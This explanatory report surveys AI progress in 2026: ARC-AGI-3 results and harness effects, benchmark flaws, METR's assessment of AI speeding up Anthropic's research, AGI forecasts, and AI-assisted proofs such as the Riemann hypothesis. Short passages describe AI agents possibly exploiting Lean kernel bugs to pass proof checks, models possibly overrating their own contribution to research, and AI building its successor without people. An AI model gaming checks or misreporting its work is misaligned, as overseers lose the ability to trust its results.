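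That objection is strong against harnesses built for particular games but much weaker against the adapter, which contains nothing about the games. The human testers also kept their memories between moves. The 99.9% therefore seems the fairer measure of what Astra can do as a complete system, while 62.7% seems fairer for comparing companies. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this mistake, including in the site's own coverage. The improvement is very large with either harness.

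### What Astra's score shows

Astra's efficiency is the best evidence that it learns. With the adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more trial and error than people, even after it could win the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were and what each control did.

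Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes prior knowledge and practice into account, but the score doesn't. It counts the actions Astra took in a game but not any similar games OpenAI may have used in training, which outsiders can't check. The test games are secret, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them directly, but a developer could still have trained it on thousands of similar games. The score also leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

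ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. Walsh told Information Age that the test covers a very specific part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

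By November, the leading models scored too close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for the test to distinguish between them. GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, though each company probably used its own adapter. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark might test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports plans for a new version every year up to the fifth, but the results page listed only three versions in late November.

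### Mathematics, programming and computer use

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best score at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). AGI Society cites OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for Astra. AI has since produced new proofs, which are evidence that this ability is real and extends beyond the benchmark. But the score is little evidence of ability in fields where answers can't be checked so exactly.

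Scores on SWE-bench Verified can overstate or understate a model's ability. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its code changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which could raise their scores without any gain in skill. Of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, at least 59.4%, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that scores well above 84% must pass some of the faulty tests, perhaps by reproducing the original programmer's fix from its training data.

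OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can operate ordinary computer programs, and AGI Society gives Astra's score as 72.6%. The meaning of that score depends on whether unfinished tasks earn credit. A system that correctly completes nine of the ten steps in an expense claim but never submits it would get 90% if each step earns equal credit and 0% if only a finished claim counts. An average of 72.6% could come from a system that finishes nearly three-quarters of its tasks or from one that gets most of the way through all of them. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but an employer usually needs the whole task finished.

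Scores can also change after a company publishes them. Fortune found that OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post for Astra, according to The Next Web. The model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within a short time. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Even honest variation of this kind affects the published score when a company picks which run to report.

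### Proposed tests of AGI

AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It found that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had directly tested Astra for several of the proposed abilities. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Other tests on the list need far more than a benchmark. The coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and the robot student test requires it to enrol at a university and pass its courses.

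AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. If one system proves theorems and another runs an office, neither has both abilities. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

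Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage covers ten tasks and runs until the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Two of the tasks involve understanding new films and novels, and two involve writing biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything. Three more are learning an unfamiliar video game, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning any published proof into a form that a computer can verify. The last three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

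Marcus thought Astra met one or two of the tasks. These are probably video games and proofs, since ARC-AGI-3 supports the first and the Navier–Stokes work supports the second. Models still invent facts. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model scored only 54 on a test of knowledge and hallucination scored from −100 to +100. Nobody appears to have published a full judgement of all ten tasks.

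Completing eight of the ten tasks is too demanding a definition of human-level intelligence. Someone who can't win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize can complete at most seven, so nearly everybody would fail.

### What a single failure proves

Walsh's prediction that Astra will fail at something an eight-year-old can do is probably right. Such a failure would refute the claim that Astra matches all human abilities, but Astra could still meet a definition that requires only most of them. A system that gets 99% of easy questions right has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong in a set of 200, so critics who look for a failure will usually find one. We can learn very little from a collection of failures about how often they happen unless someone also counts the successes.

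A model may also fail a test for reasons outside the model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, yet the model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its score on the benchmark's public games nearly tripled once it could retain its earlier reasoning. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, a critic should repeat the task with different wording and a sensible harness (the software that runs the model during the test).

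Repeatable failures on easy tasks weaken the case for general ability. They show that an examiner can't infer a model's easier skills from its harder ones, as they could with a person, and has to test each ability separately.

Astra's other results suggest that its gains were uneven. According to The Next Web, the research firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its broad Intelligence Index at launch, the same score as the model it replaced. Astra hallucinated much less and did better on long office tasks, but it did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came with no overall gain on this index. That is evidence that the improvement did not transfer broadly, though an index of familiar tests may miss the improvement in learning that ARC-AGI-3 measures.

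When Artificial Analysis added many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks to its index in the autumn, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports. Practice with public tests may have raised their earlier scores, or the models may be worse at ambiguous tasks. The index introduced secrecy and ambiguity at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed.

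### Trials on real work

Real work is a harder test, partly because nobody has prepared it for a machine. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop, run entirely by AI, that lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind with the rent and approved staff leave without accounting for the consequences. Most benchmarks don't measure such failures of judgement. But one shop is weak evidence, since many new shops run by people also lose money, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

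Huxiu also reports a favourable trial of Astra by Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton. Astra spent several days building a walk-through Library of Alexandria, with readable scrolls and competing theories of how the library was destroyed. The project combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling, which makes it better evidence of breadth than any single score. But like most of the people who gave the first positive reports, Mollick had early access and chose the task himself. A stronger trial would give many ordinary assignments to both people and AI, and have judges assess the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them.

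### Results that would settle more

A test of general learning should use kinds of task that the developer could not have trained for. The simplest way to ensure this is to write the tasks after the model is finished. People and AI systems would each get one attempt and the same limited number of actions, and could use their memory as usual. The tasks should also differ from one another. For example, a system might have to learn a board game, an invented language and the filing rules of an imaginary company. If it did well on all of them, task-specific practice would be a poor explanation for the results.

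Researchers could also give a system twenty new games in a row and see whether it needs fewer actions in later games. People carry useful habits from one game to the next. Huxiu points out that Astra discards its invented notation after each game, so it may approach the twentieth game much as it did the first.

The history of ARC-AGI is already a rough version of this test. Versions of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, yet when ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored above 0.5% on it. Suppose a model is finished before the fourth version appears and does about as well as people on its first attempt. That will be strong evidence of general learning. If scores instead start near zero again and reach 100% within a year, developers may just have trained for one more kind of task.

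Low initial scores on a new version of ARC Prize's test would still be ambiguous, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Existing models will therefore always score poorly on a new version at first. For a fairer test, the designers would have to choose tasks without first checking which ones AI fails.

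## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies have claimed for some time that AI speeds up their own research, but outsiders could rarely check. The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, the efficiency of training methods and spending on AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

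### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, the last year brought as much progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to METR (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). METR's overall judgement is less precise. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

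The result depends on how the scores are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which made the later rise look steeper than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

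Epoch AI's data show no recent acceleration across the industry as a whole. The best score on its index has risen steadily, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Anthropic could have sped up without changing that trend if it was catching up with the leaders. For example, a company that was improving by 14 points a year, like the leaders, but was 10 points behind them would have to gain 24 points to draw level in a year. That is 1.7 times its old pace, even though the leaders have not sped up. METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic, between 2023 and 2025, among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

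Epoch AI's line also covers only models that outsiders can test, while METR had scores for Anthropic's unreleased ones. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its usual pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. They do make it less likely, but three models is a small sample, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet repeat the tests.

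### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so the 80% applies to autumn 2026, not the whole year.

If compute kept growing at its old rate, the rest of Anthropic's research must have sped up by more than its overall progress. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the earlier progress came from adding compute and how much from better methods, but if the split was even, better methods would have to arrive 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

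Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

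The twelvefold figure also fits poorly with the measured pace. In the standard research formula, λ is how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 0.6, a twelvefold rise in effort would make progress about 4.4 times as fast. Either people overestimate the help they get, or something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, slows them down.

METR heard in interviews that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In his response, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

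### What the public can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying the full version was about 100 pages long. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

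Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including the 80% and the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR acknowledges this, and adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. One reason to trust METR is that Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions freely. Another is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they apparently changed their minds because of the data. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and reports of fast progress appeal to investors. The company also chose which data METR saw, and withheld a small amount that it considered too sensitive.

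Most of the tasks behind the AECI have answers that are easy to check. This probably favours AI, since reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. It also means the AECI does not show how much faster the models are improving at work that needs judgement. METR also lists reasons its estimate may be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

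### Anthropic's earlier claims

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey whose questions were coarse and framed in ways that could affect the answers. METR also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating it completely.

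Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and that in engineering it could find its own method once somebody had set the goal. It was much weaker at choosing goals. The essay also reported that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

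What eight times as much code means for research is less obvious. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued in July that it implies each researcher was getting more than twice as much done, thanks to coding agents alone. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. Here is a simple model of this kind:

research output = code^*s* × other work^(1−*s*)

The exponent *s* represents how much coding matters to research output. If *s* is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code yields 8^(1/3), or twice as much research. If half of the new lines are padding, the gain is only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times as much. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. If λ is below 1, a researcher who gets twice as much done less than doubles the pace of progress.

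In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from its figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The numerical difference is small, but "not yet" suggests a comfortable margin that the private figures didn't show.

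The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

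### The R&D Automation Index

In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure of automation, the R&D Automation Index. The index is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index could be too high if they overrated their own contribution.

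The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A doubling therefore requires AI to help a great deal with the other 74%, which fits what METR heard about assistance.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These dates are imprecise because they rest on only two measurements. If the February share is taken as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later, while an S-shaped curve reaches 50% in October 2026 and 99% in the summer of 2027. Both projections also depend on the remaining work being like the work Claude has already taken over. If companies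 automate the easiest tasks first, the last tasks, which are likely to include setting research goals, will take longer.

### OpenAI's research intern and Naam's doubts

OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. It aims to reach its next goal, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

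OpenAI's agents still need a lot of supervision. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed. In October the agents completed 35% of such tasks. If people were still intervening as often, the agents completed fewer than 18% of them without help.

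Ramez Naam, an author and investor, doubts that any of this amounts to an explosion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures weaken that interpretation, because the completion rate for tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. His estimates of reliability are harder to dispute, because the agents' 80% time horizon on these tasks has grown slowly. People can build on work that is right half the time if they check it, so AI can speed up research well before it is dependable. But to replace the people who check its work, AI would need the reliability that Naam finds missing.

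### One jump, a rising pace or a loop

A speed-up can follow several patterns, with very different consequences. In the table, a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI began to help with the research.

| Pattern | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | If the company stops adding staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time speed-up | 19 | 19 | 19 | The pace falls as new ideas get harder to find |
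| Rising speed-up | 19 | 24 | 30 | The pace stops rising and later falls |
| Self-sustaining loop | 19 | 24 | 30 | The pace keeps rising |

One-time speed-ups have happened before. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index became about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That change in method explains the speed-up without AI having accelerated its own development. The pace then held steady for two years.

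METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over roughly a year, so it doesn't show whether the pace jumped once or kept rising. If the pace had jumped to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and stayed there, the models would have improved just as much as if it had climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8 times. But Anthropic would now be moving at 1.9 times its old pace in the first case and 2.8 times in the second.

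Some evidence suggests that the pace is still rising. Anthropic's estimates have risen from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Claude leads far more of the research than it did in February, and staff report twice the benefit they did a few months ago. However, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 all lie within the margin of error of METR's estimate, and the staff reports are unreliable. The speed-up is probably rising if AI's contribution is growing as quickly as the automation index suggests, but the benchmark scores alone don't establish this.

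A self-sustaining loop is harder to detect because its first years can look the same as a rising speed-up. A company could tell them apart by freezing its staff and its supply of chips and watching the effect on progress, but no leading company is likely to try that.

One indirect test is whether AI supplies enough research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. In theory, with a fixed human staff, AI's share of all research effort must exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the returns to research. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the present share. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, progress is about 1.72 times as fast as it would be without AI. With λ at 0.6, that speedup requires 2.5 times as much research effort, so AI supplies about 60% of the total. If half of the earlier progress came from compute, the same calculation gives 77%.

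Both shares are above the 53% threshold implied by Ho and Whitfill's estimate of *r* for language models, but below the 83% threshold for an *r* of 1.2 and the 93% threshold for Tadepalli's estimate. If λ is 1, the shares are only 42% and 59%. Anthropic may therefore be near a self-sustaining loop or well short of one, and the public data aren't enough to tell which. The calculation also treats AI's effort as interchangeable with people's, which is doubtful while people still have to make the most important contributions.

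METR found no sign that algorithms, data or compute would stop progress in the next twelve months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of further acceleration. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation leads to fully automated self-improvement in less than a year. That would require the current trend to continue through the kinds of work that AI does worst, such as deciding which research is worth doing. METR's separate tests in November showed some progress on such work, but from a low level.

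### How the forecasts have moved

Mowshowitz says METR's assessment persuaded many people that advanced AI would come sooner, but changed his own view only a little because he already expected something similar. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also considers the measured speed-up several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which an intelligence explosion starts in 2027. Being ahead supports the early part of that scenario, but the later part depends on AI taking over research from people, which hasn't happened yet.

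In November, Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. His standard is a modest one he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast when an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported in May that he put the chance at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

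The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. They gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, their median date was 2050, and a separate group of forecasters with excellent records said 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts gave AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly 40%, half of the 80%. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

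Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has two questions about AGI. In July its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Both require a single system to pass several tests. To meet the weaker standard, it has to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. To meet the stronger standard, it has to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, write programs, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Several of these tasks look easy for the models of 2026, so the dates may partly reflect how long it will take someone to run the full set on one system.

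| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the cognitive things people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four fairly modest tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
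| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The forecasts from the institute and from Metaculus are older than METR's assessment, so they don't show how those groups reacted to it.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The two Metaculus dates roughly show how much a definition matters. Broadly similar forecasters answered both questions, and the harder definition moved the date by just over four years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, two groups used the same definition and their forecasts differed by three years. This suggests that changing the definition can matter about as much as changing the forecasters.

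Legg and the institute's experts are even further apart than the table suggests, because their standards differ so much. An agent that meets Legg's standard by doing what people can typically do might still be a mediocre lawyer, accountant and translator. The institute's definition requires it to outperform nine out of ten professionals in each of those jobs and in every other desk job, so falling short in a single occupation would delay AGI. Someone could accept Legg's 65% and still expect the institute's version of AGI to take another decade or more.

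Clark's milestone doesn't fit on the same scale, because a system could automate AI research without being AGI, or be AGI without automating AI research. The forecasts are connected only if automated research would quickly supply whatever abilities were still missing. People who believe it would tend to give early dates for every definition, because they expect one milestone to bring the others soon after, while people who doubt it can expect the milestones to be decades apart.

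Some disagreement remains even when the definition is fixed. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that description more precise and put the probability of such AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It still described AI at least this capable as plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The two forecasts concerned nearly the same system but differed on how quickly AI would learn to do the parts of research that people still do.

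## Whether science and the economy are accelerating

Mathematics sped up enormously in 2026, but the economy shows much less sign of change. In May, a language model from OpenAI settled a fairly well-known problem in geometry, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude.

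### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … to complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function equals zero at every negative even integer. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

The zeros matter because they limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating them gives about 38,000 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't exceed about 1.1 million, and a similar limit applies however far anyone counts. Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but a proof has to cover all of them.

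Alpöge described his method in a four-page note, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He added that his account of those parts, which he drew from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

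So a person chose the approach, and the model did much of the hardest work. This account relies on the word of an Anthropic employee, in the week that the company's shares began trading, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes. Still, Alpöge admits that he doesn't understand parts of his own proof, which makes it hard to argue that Claude only wrote up his ideas.

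The work took about six weeks. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis, but the attempt produced a smaller result about the zeta function's zeros.

### What the computer checks establish

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

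The proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. On 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, since experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same raw proof.
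3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one, as two independent tools confirmed.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers.

Only the first reason depends on human judgement. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but it can't check whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and a small error in the wording could make the problem easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a more convenient version.

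The fourth reason used to be weaker than it looked. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner had just written a checker called con-leche to deal with this. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

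*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 modules of the code and found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length, and that version has also passed the checks.

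Together these checks make a logical error extremely unlikely. They also cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families of functions that some mathematicians include in that hypothesis.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so neither the listing nor the delay is evidence of a fault in the proof. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

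### Whether a proof nobody understands is progress

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), arguing that something counts as a proof only if it gives people insight they can share. By that definition, Alpöge hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis yet.

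This seems too strict, because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers in 1976, but it was certain to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. The test now has that guarantee, and many other results that assumed the hypothesis became theorems at the same time.

De Toffoli and Duede argue more convincingly that mathematicians usually get new methods from a proof as well as a new fact, and nobody can apply a method buried in 17 million lines. Terence Tao of UCLA argued in a lecture last summer that his field should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining the proof and finding its best form (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). If digestion doesn't speed up, mathematicians will accumulate true statements much faster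 than ideas.

It is uncertain how many new ideas the Riemann proof contains. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full one, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that this earlier proof combined many familiar ideas. But his first impression of the Riemann proof was that it does something completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

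### The other results of the autumn

OpenAI's proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow sometimes "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite, which can't happen in a real fluid. Scientific American reports that OpenAI said Lean had certified the proof. It also reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of taking up the problem after learning how he and Alpöge were attacking a related one. OpenAI denied this. Human experts haven't yet verified the proof as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

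Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. The determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers illustrate the difference. Both are sums of a huge number of products, and the only difference is that the determinant has minus signs on some of them. Those signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 table almost instantly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

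Lean accepted both proofs, but whether the formal statements in Anthropic's paper match its mathematical claims "was judged only by AI readers", according to a passage of the paper quoted in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The VP and VNP result is therefore less secure than the Riemann proof, whose statement people had vetted in advance.

The proposals in physics are much less certain. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, used the model GPT-6 Astra to write an 83-page paper proposing a theory that would combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, at least for empty space. Other physicists contest the theory, and nobody has verified it. Chandrasekaran claims that it reproduces the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole. Any good theory of quantum gravity should do this, and several rival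 theories also do.

Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at UC Santa Barbara, worked with Astra on how to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and most of their forces, on a grid of points. Physicists need such a grid to simulate a theory by computer. Craig supplied the strategy, Astra led the detailed proofs, and the proof-checking program Lean verified parts of them. He calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

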